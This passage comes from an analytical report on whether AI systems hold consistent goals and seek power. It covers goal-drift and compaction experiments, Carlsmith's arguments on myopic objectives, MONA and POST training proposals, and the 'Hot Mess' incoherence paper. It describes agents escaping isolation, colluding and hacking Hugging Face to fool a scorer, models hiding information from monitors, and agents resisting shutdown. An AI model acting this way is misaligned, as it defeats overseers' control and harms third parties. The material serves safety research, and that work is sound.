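In one test, models assigned either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions read emails and news articles over 30 steps that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit models and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions models. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt also told the models to pursue only their own goal and ignore the other.

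Another test was closer to a plan for power, because the model had to pursue a means and then return to its end. Its real goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund it managed reached a certain size. It then had to notice this, sell its shares in polluting companies and buy shares in cleaner ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, even when it had pursued profit for 64 steps and its history exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Across the models, failing to sell old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

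This kind of drift should not reassure us, because an agent that gathers power for some purpose and then forgets the purpose may go on gathering power. Arike and colleagues had a similar worry, that a system might start treating an instrumental goal, such as making money, as permanent, and they designed the test to look for early signs of this.

They also investigated why the models drifted. When they replaced the profit-making phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, the models mostly drifted much less, so the length of the history didn't explain the drift. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their own history. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not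 statistically significant.

A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Under pressure from messages and news, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they had to take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest test of switching goals, only GPT-5.1 always recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

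The researchers also rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, replacing the goal of profit with the goal of low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. So a record of past behaviour can pass an objective from one model to another, or preserve it after the instructions change, much as the paperclip story requires. But this sensitivity to the record would also let anyone who can edit it redirect the plan. The effect also depends on the setting, since most of the models recovered much better when the task was to rank patients in a simulated emergency room.

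Drift may also have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three AI coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. When told to put efficiency before security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but violated the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It drifted very little when told to put security first. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, had different leanings. It sometimes exposed personal data that it was supposed to anonymise, after reading comments that the full data would be more useful.

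The codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived, as Saebo and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the experiment suggests that a goal-drift score can be misleading about how constant a model's values are. GPT-5 mini drifted from its instruction towards a value it seems to have acquired in training. Its behaviour is compatible with a fairly constant preference for security that the instruction suppressed only for a while. Arike and colleagues likewise tested only goals they had put in the prompt, and say the results may not apply to goals that models acquire in training.

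### What survives in the notes

An agent that works for many hours produces more text than a model can read at once. The program running the agent therefore periodically asks the model for a summary, deletes the history, and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, is a fairly direct test of whether an agent can keep following a plan from notes alone.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. More frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 went through more than a dozen compactions in some runs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks. The agents could reread the files they had written, so they could usually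 recover what they were making and how far they had got.

The models were much worse at retaining rules about what they were not allowed to do. One task had three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth about 1.9 and the thirtieth about 2.7. Opus 4.6 left out far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. In 44 real programming sessions, the next summary omitted 6 per cent of users' requirements for the product, but about 36 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

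This combination is worrying for a long plan because an agent's notes may preserve its objective better than the limits on how to pursue it. The experiment doesn't show that lost rules lead to misbehaviour, because the agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction. The lost rules were also prompt instructions, and compaction would not remove an inhibition learned in training. Developers can also easily repeat important rules after every summary.

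### What long tasks show about coherence

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of software task that each model should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

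In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 at 89 days. If that rate continued, a 16-hour horizon would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about ten months. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the 89-day estimate comes from a set of tasks that it has already had to revise once.

Even a horizon of several weeks would fall short of what a plan to take power requires. The horizon refers to the time a person needs, and an AI agent may do the same work much faster, so the agent might never have to keep to an aim for weeks. The headline figure also allows the agent to fail half the time. METR publishes a second figure for 80 per cent reliability, which is always much shorter and would matter more to an agent with only one chance to take power. People also set METR's tasks and want them done, whereas a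 covert plan would have to succeed despite people looking for it.

The measure is still good evidence of execution coherence. A model can't finish a task that would take an expert 16 hours if it keeps abandoning its earlier decisions, unless something else in the system keeps bringing it back to them. But the measure is hardly evidence of constancy, because each task has its own instructions and METR does not test whether the model pursues the same outcome across tasks. A model could score very well by adopting whatever goal each prompt contains and dropping it at the end.

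An agent may not need one goal throughout a task. A programming agent might want to reproduce a bug whenever it reads a complaint, change the code whenever it has reproduced a bug, and write a report whenever the tests pass. Each result would trigger the next want, so the agent would reliably turn complaints into reports without wanting a report at the start. Training could produce such a chain for work it covered many times, but would be less likely to produce one for seizing a company's budget, because it would not have rewarded those steps in that order. To seize the budget, the agent would probably need to represent the final result and work backwards from it at least once, then keep the plan somewhere its later wants would lead it to look.

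## Are short, task-sized objectives enough for dangerous power-seeking?

The travel assistant would have to follow one plan for three months to take control of its company's travel budget. A defender of the risk argument can reply that dangerous power-seeking doesn't require such a long plan. An assistant whose only objective is to get one traveller home tonight already has a reason to use its manager's password, and it can act on that reason before the context changes. If so, AI systems could seek power even if the critics are right that they will have no lasting goals.

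### Task-scoped objectives and short horizons

An objective can be short in two senses. It can be task-scoped, meaning the system has it only while working on a given task, unlike a standing goal, which the system brings to every task. It can also have a short temporal horizon, meaning the outcomes the system cares about lie close to the present. The travel assistant's objective could be short in either sense, both, or neither.

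| | Outcome comes soon | Outcome lies far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Objective lasts for one task | Get this traveller home tonight | Keep this company's travel costs down for five years |
| Objective is present in every task | Satisfy whoever is in the chat before it ends | Make sure that no traveller is ever stranded again |

All four count as objectives under Carlsmith's definition, which includes "episodic" planners that have no aims until somebody gives them a task. For the argument about power, the columns of the table matter more than the rows. An assistant told to keep costs down for five years would do better if it controlled the budget, even if its objective came from a prompt and will vanish when the company cancels the contract. An assistant whose goal in every job is to satisfy whoever is in the chat would not satisfy the current customer any better by controlling the budget three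 months from now. Constancy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having an objective that makes a long bid for power worthwhile.

Carlsmith calls objectives with a short horizon "myopic" and thinks they would help with safety. A myopic system has less time to gain power that people are not already offering it, and less reason to accept a cost now for a benefit later. For example, it would have little reason to behave well for months so that its designers would release it. He also thinks a myopic system would be more likely than one with long-term objectives to give up power it had finished using.

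### Fetching coffee in five minutes

In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who has to fetch a coffee within five minutes. If they cannot take over the world in that time, taking it over would not help them get the coffee. They also need time to use the power once they have it. If the coffee machine takes two minutes to make a cup, they would have to gain any power they want for this purpose within three minutes.

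This removes the motive for a takeover but not for quicker ways of gaining power. If somebody has locked the kitchen, and the agent can get the key in thirty seconds by pretending to be the manager, the deadline gives it no reason to hold back. A deadline only rules out kinds of power that take too long to acquire, and how long they take depends on the agent. The times below are invented, and the last column is for an agent that does everything a hundred times faster.

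| Way of getting power | Slower agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use a password it has already found | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Break into extra computers | 2 hours | 72 seconds |
| Persuade the finance department to hand over a budget | 90 days | 22 hours |

With three minutes to spare, the slower agent has no reason to break into extra computers, but the faster one does. This is why Carlsmith warned in 2021 that the time that is "short enough to be safe" can change as systems become more capable. He added that an extremely capable system may be able to do a lot of harm even in a short time.

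The last row of the table probably overstates the faster agent's advantage, because the finance department would not read its emails a hundred times faster. Plans that depend on people or physical equipment speed up less than plans that run entirely on computers, so a short deadline should protect against a military or political takeover for longer than it protects against hacking.

A deadline also has to be part of what the agent wants. An agent that wants coffee in five minutes but would value it almost as much tomorrow has a much longer horizon than the instruction suggests. Carlsmith also mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that an AI could interfere with whatever measures the time, for instance by stopping its own internal clock.

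Even a five-minute errand gives an agent a reason to seek one kind of power, the ability to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper about testing whether AI agents accept shutdown, cites work by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who reported that unfinished tasks lead some leading language models to resist shutdown. An agent that works through one task after another always has an unfinished task, so it might resist at any time. But this does not amount to a long plan, because an agent with no other aims has no reason to care whether anyone switches it off once the coffee is on the desk.

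Carlsmith thinks the time horizon is generally a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of everything it could ever affect. The reasons for expecting AI to plan support a much shorter horizon, since people will want AI to make money over the next year, and that requires it to care only about that year. But a year is a long time compared with five minutes, and an agent with a year to make money might well have time to seize something valuable and use it.

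### An agent that wants only one paperclip

Another way to limit an objective is to limit how much the AI must achieve. In 2014, Bostrom described an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip. The AI takes over the world anyway, so that it can repeatedly check that the paperclip exists and make some spares. Its goal is tiny but has no deadline, so the AI has all the time it needs to take over.

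Suppose an AI scores a world 1 if it contains at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. The AI has made and checked a paperclip, and is 99.99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. Leaving things as they are has an expected score of 0.9999, so even a perfect takeover can add only 0.0001. If the takeover fails, people will switch the AI off and may melt the paperclip.

- If people would certainly melt it, the AI should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 99.99 per cent.
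- If there is a 90 per cent chance that they would leave it alone, the chance of success still has to be above 99.9 per cent.
- If the AI also minds deceiving people, and minds it even a five-thousandth as much as it wants the paperclip, it should not attempt a takeover that involves deception, even one that is certain to succeed.

So the AI has to be able to take over with almost no risk or downside by its own standards. Carlsmith makes this point without the numbers. He finds the example silly but useful, because its silliness shows how nearly "free" Bostrom imagines the takeover to be. Bostrom's reasoning still holds for an AI that powerful. A superintelligent system with many easy routes to power could also look for one that its dislike of deception did not rule out, perhaps by saying only things that are technically true.

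For less powerful systems, the example shows that the motive for seeking power depends on how much better the agent could do with it. Carlsmith's 2025 essay accounts for this by comparing an AI's best option for seizing power with its best option for not doing so. He gives the example of an employee who could steal ten million dollars from her company. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she likes her present life, how much she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An agent that has already made its paperclip is like an employee who is very happy with her job, because it has little to gain by seizing power.

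Now suppose the paperclip agent has no wire, and the only wire is in a cupboard it has no permission to open. Its best permitted option scores 0. If it cares only about its objective, any unauthorised plan with a 1 per cent chance of success is now better than behaving well. The objective is as small as before, but the agent would gain a hundred times as much from that 1 per cent chance as it would previously have gained from a guaranteed takeover. We should therefore worry about short, modest objectives mainly when an agent cannot achieve them by permitted means.

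### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

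OpenAI allowed Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate what the agents had done and why. They based their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

In each exercise, the agent was told to break into a program through one specified weakness, submit a hidden piece of data as proof, and expect to fail if it used any other method. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to complete through the specified weakness. Many agents concluded that their exercise was impossible and looked for a way to pass anyway.

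The agents soon found out how to work out the right answers, so they did not need to steal them. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read these records, so an agent could have got a perfect score just by handing in the answer.

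The researchers had an AI model read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
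| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Get a fresh copy of the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail, and they warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used, made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The figure of 97 out of 100 is still hard to dismiss, because it agrees with the agents' messages and the projects they spent their time on.

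Carlsmith's 2021 report lists examples of power-seeking, including escaping from a contained environment, hacking, gaining unauthorised sources of information, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. The agents did all of these, apparently to pass a test. This is good evidence that power-seeking does not require a grand or lasting goal.

The attack on Hugging Face also bears on whether planners leave unauthorised options out of their search, as the grid system does on the weak reading. These agents did not leave them out, though they often noted that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. When one agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as probably unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people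 to get into a system). So the agents had some inhibition about manipulating a person and much less about breaking into a company's computers. Shard theorists would not be surprised by this difference, but we would also expect it if developers had trained the models harder against manipulation than against hacking.

### A task, a score or a role?

There are at least three explanations of the agents' motives, and they lead to different expectations about other situations. The simplest is that the agents sought power to complete a task. One of the main coordinators seems to fit this explanation. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program in its own exercise and asked other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is how Carlsmith expects a myopic agent to treat power that is no longer useful.

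But the agents knew they were not doing the task as instructed and were trying to get a passing score. They may therefore have had a learned drive to score well, which training would have strengthened whenever undetected cheating earned a high score. Such a drive would be a standing goal with a short horizon. It would be active whenever an agent believed its work was being graded, and it might be weak or absent in ordinary use.

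The incident does not show which of these is right. Nor does it test Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning alone will not make systems prefer reward to finishing their tasks. An agent cannot honestly finish an impossible exercise, so it never has to choose between the two. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to give agents exercises that they could complete honestly, but where cheating would be an easier way to get the same score. Wijk and colleagues were also not asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

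Neither explanation covers everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would only help the others, and some arranged for information to reach the others after their own run had ended. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", but others still had large budgets left. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had rewarded collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which may explain some of this. Whatever the cause, these agents were working towards results that would come after their own runs had ended, so an objective that begins with one agent's task can extend beyond it.

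The third possibility is that the agents were playing a role. Language models learn from a lot of fiction about artificial minds that find each other and conspire, and the agents' excitement when they discovered one another reads a little like that fiction. Role-play might explain their tone, but it doesn't explain well the several days of technical work in which they tested their ideas and dropped the ones that failed. Nobody had given them a story to act out, and they were right to think that they were in an evaluation. Role-play would also have made little difference to Hugging Face. It would matter more for predicting what the same models will do elsewhere, because a model playing a role might drop it when the setting changed.

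Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives her personal view that the incident is more than half of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. One commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, because a system that tries very hard to complete its task may simply find communication and concealment useful. The two views are closer than they look, because Cotra also says that these agents were not playing a long game. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she includes the length of their misaligned goals among the things that would have to increase. The incident therefore strongly supports the claim that short objectives can lead to hacking and deception, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they can lead to a takeover.

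### Can developers keep objectives short?

If distant aims are more dangerous, developers might try to build only systems with short-term aims. Carlsmith sees problems with relying on this. People have long-term aims and will want AI to run factories, manage scientific experiments and pursue political goals. A company could split this work into short tasks for myopic systems, which could even write long-term plans for people to carry out. But competition would encourage companies to remove the people, who would slow the work down.

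Carlsmith also worries that developers may not be able to control the horizon, since training selects systems for how they behave and does not set their objectives directly. He expects reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps to produce longer horizons by default. But he notes that systems often learn to pursue something that gives quicker feedback than the result their designers wanted, which might favour shorter horizons. He also thinks a short horizon may be easier to produce and check for than most other properties of an objective, because it is a coarse property.

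By 2025, Carlsmith saw no strong argument that AI with an unlimited time horizon would be commercially useful. He thought many useful tasks were too short to encourage pursuing resources on a large scale, although helping a company grow over five years or managing someone's retirement savings might be long enough. But an unlimited horizon could arise by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might also come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

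#### Training that looks one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to stop reinforcement learning from teaching long schemes, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the sum of the rewards that follow it, so an early action can earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. MONA adjusts each action using only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for what comes next.

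Suppose an AI first writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software. It earns a reward for correct tests, even if they aren't thorough, and then another for software that passes them. The rewards in this table are invented.

| Tests the AI writes | Immediate reward | Later reward for the software | Ordinary total | Overseer's approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
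| Trivially easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the next stage easier. Under MONA, the reward from that later stage does not affect how the AI learns to write tests, so training favours thorough ones. The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps whose usefulness it cannot see, and does not have to catch the AI cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this test-writing task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It earned high rewards, but its software did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model they trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did much better on the separate tests. In another experiment, the model had to decide on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for any mention of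 the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to record the nationality in a hidden form, but MONA did not. In a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when an agent chooses an action, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present ones. But what a trained system pursues may differ from what its training rewarded. They point out that a model that has acquired a character of its own might still pursue a scheme that MONA never encouraged. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it cannot prevent cheating that takes only one step.

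MONA can also limit what an AI learns. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved such a move in advance, so an AI trained with MONA would be less likely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited. The two language model experiments had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days. Scoring the result of each action also becomes harder as the actions get bigger. If a developer treats a whole day's work as one step, an agent could carry out a plan like the one against Hugging Face within that step.

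#### Indifference to running longer

Elliott Thornley, who argued that capable agents can have gaps in their preferences, has proposed using such gaps to make AI accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his condition, "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a complete history of what happens until the agent stops. An agent that satisfies POST may prefer one ten-minute trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-minute trajectory and a five-minute one.

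To satisfy POST, the travel assistant needs a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than ordinary indifference. Suppose it prefers a ten-minute conversation in which it finds a cheap flight to one in which it finds an expensive flight. If it were indifferent between the expensive-flight conversation and a five-minute one, it would have to prefer the cheap-flight conversation to the five-minute one, which POST forbids. Critics often treat missing preferences as a reason to doubt that AI will behave like a utility maximiser, but Thornley wants designers to create them deliberately.

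Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have tried to train agents with this property. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. The training method reduces the reward when an agent keeps playing games of the same length. To see why this works, suppose an agent plays ten games, can choose a short or a long one each time, and does not remember its earlier choices. It earns 1 point for collecting all the coins available in a game of that length, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier game of the same length. If it always chooses the long game, it earns about 6.5 points. If it chooses at random with equal probability, it earns about 8.0 on average, which is the best it can do.

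Cullen and colleagues score agents on whether they choose each game length equally often, and on how well they collect coins given that length. They conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. Their evidence comes from small grid worlds, where the designers can list every possible length and count every coin. An agent that chooses at random will still delay the end of the game half the time when it can do so without giving anything up, though the hope is that it will not go to any trouble to do so.

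POST restrains only one motive for seeking power, and it does not make an agent's objective shorter. If the engineers switched the grid system off two hours into the storm, a system that satisfied POST would have no preference between that and running for all twelve. But suppose they left the system running and only took the controls away. That history would last twelve hours, as would one in which the system locked the engineers out, so the system could prefer the second.

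## Do today's AI models pursue consistent goals?

MONA and POST are attempts to give AI systems particular kinds of objectives. Other researchers have tried to measure how consistent existing models are. Some test whether a model repeats its mistakes, some whether its preferences are consistent with one another, and some how hard it works towards a goal in its instructions. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and not all of them concern goals.

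### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Suppose a company sends the travel assistant the same request for a ticket to Leeds 30 times. If the assistant books Leicester every time, it makes a consistent mistake. If it books Leeds 20 times and ten other towns once each, its mistakes have little in common. In statistics, bias is the consistent part of an error and variance is the inconsistent part.

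Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to study how AI models fail. The team included Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose claim that smarter systems behave less coherently inspired the study. An AI that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, so most of its error should be bias. An AI that is a "hot mess", and acts in ways that further no goal, should show mostly variance. The researchers therefore measured what share of a model's error is variance:

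- Error = Bias² + Variance
- Error-incoherence = total variance over all questions ÷ total error over all questions

Error-incoherence runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a model gives the same answer every time, so any mistake is consistent. At 1, its average answer is right, and its mistakes vary around that average. A model can make far fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

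In most experiments, the researchers ran each model at least 30 times on every question and averaged the results. Bias depends on how far this average is from the correct answer, and variance depends on how far individual runs are from the average. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The Brier score, which adds up squared differences, gave similar patterns.

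| Task | What the model does | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers very hard multiple-choice science questions | Its answers with the correct one |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | Its answers with the correct one |
| SWE-bench | Fixes real faults in software | The tests its code passes with a perfect result |
| Safety questions | Answers questions about, for example, being disconnected | Its answers with the one a safe model should give, or with one another |
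| Synthetic optimiser | Predicts steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface | Where it ends up with the lowest point |

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers did the work in summer 2025, so the results don't cover the more capable agents released since.

### A test that a model passes nine times in ten

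Suppose a model writes code that has to pass one test, and it succeeds in 9 runs out of 10. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

1. The average result is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of a perfect 1. The squared bias is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
2. Nine runs in ten differ from the average by 0.1, and one in ten differs from it by 0.9. The variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.
3. The total error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, which is the failure rate.
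4. Error-incoherence is 0.09 ÷ 0.1 = 0.9.

If a model passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the error is their sum, 1 − p. The variance's share of the error is therefore p, the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
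| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

On a single pass/fail test, a model becomes more "incoherent" simply by getting better. A model that fails every time has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that fails once in a hundred runs has an error-incoherence of 0.99. When a task has several tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass if the model had tried again. That is useful to know, but it is probably not what people imagine when they hear that advanced AI is becoming incoherent.

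### Longer runs, larger models and repeated attempts

The most consistent finding of Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence rises with run length. Models' errors varied more in the groups of questions where they reasoned more or took more actions. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost from run to run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

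Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs.

Runs with the same overall score can differ in error-incoherence because most software tasks have more than one test. Suppose a task has two tests. Short runs always pass one and always fail the other, so they pass half the tests and have an error-incoherence of 0. Long runs pass each test half the time, so they also pass half the tests on average, but their error-incoherence is 0.5. The finding therefore shows that the failures of longer runs are less repeatable, which we could not learn from the scores alone.

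The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions but slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the increase as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but the error-incoherence of Meta's Llama 3 models did not rise with size even on the hardest questions. A rise is also hard to interpret because larger models get more answers right, which can raise error-incoherence by itself, as the single test shows.

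The synthetic optimiser was a more controlled test. The researchers trained networks of between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves in small steps to the lowest point of a surface. Each trained network then took 2,048 steps of its own to try to reach that point. Larger networks ended up closer to it, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps. This would be reassuring if it also held for powerful AI, since the usual fear is that a system will become good at pursuing goals before it has the right one. But these networks learned only to copy single steps, and their training did not reward them for reaching the lowest point. Systems that developers train on results might learn the two things in a different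 order.

Hägele and colleagues also include a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The instructions described coherence in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. One LessWrong commenter objected that these are different things, because someone with many complicated goals may pursue all of them skilfully. The survey is evidence of how people use the word "coherent", but only weak evidence about AI.

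Developers can reduce error-incoherence by ensembling, which means combining several attempts. When researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If a question has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. The researchers point out that an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo an action and try again. But it can often draft a plan several times before acting, so ensembling could still help with its decisions.

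Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This seems to conflict with the finding about longer runs, but the two comparisons differ. Developers set the budget in advance for every run, whereas a run that is unusually long for its question may be one in which the model got lost. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their mistakes.

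### What critics of the paper dispute

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent and not to reflect any stable goal. A post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes that the experiments support this. RobertM's main complaint is that the paper defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is not the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but that is no reason to think it could not pursue a goal against people's interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. RobertM also thinks that the paper emphasises the few cases in which larger models had more incoherent errors, and that the small networks in the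 optimiser experiment failed from a lack of ability, not from pursuing the wrong goal.

One of the researchers agreed with some of this in the comments and said they would now call what they measured "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether errors repeat from one run to another. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from "in-context error consistency", which is whether the errors within one run are consistent with each other. They also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and the blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

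Comparing a system's mistakes across runs cannot rule out a well-organised pursuit of a bad objective within one run. Suppose the travel assistant makes a serious mistake in three runs out of 30. In one it hides a fare from the manager, in another it raises its own spending limit, and in the third it cancels a rival booking. These mistakes count mostly as variance because they differ, but the assistant may have planned each of them carefully. This matters for Carlsmith's argument because his prediction concerns the objectives a system has in a particular circumstance.

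Also in the comments, one of the paper's researchers argued that an AI scheming towards a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM, answering a different commenter, wrote that such an AI would look friendly while anybody was measuring it. RobertM seems to be right about the paper's experiments, which consist of questions and tasks with known answers. A scheming model would have every reason to answer these correctly, so its remaining errors would be unintentional and might well vary rather than show a consistent bias.

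A critic might also object that variation can be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs on some hands and not others to stay unpredictable, and one commenter noted that a measure like this one could count such play as incoherent. Another commenter defended the paper's general approach, arguing that if AI systems became very good at pursuing goals before training gave them the right ones, we would expect them to fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against that scenario. The commenter called this evidence "extremely weak".

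A second LessWrong critic accepted the correlation between length and error-incoherence but argued that the experiments do not establish what causes it. Many questions may offer only one tempting wrong answer to someone who thinks briefly, but several to someone who thinks for longer. Suppose a model gets such a question right in 60 per cent of runs, whether they are short or long:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Error-incoherence (Brier score) |
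|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Long runs | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0.73 |

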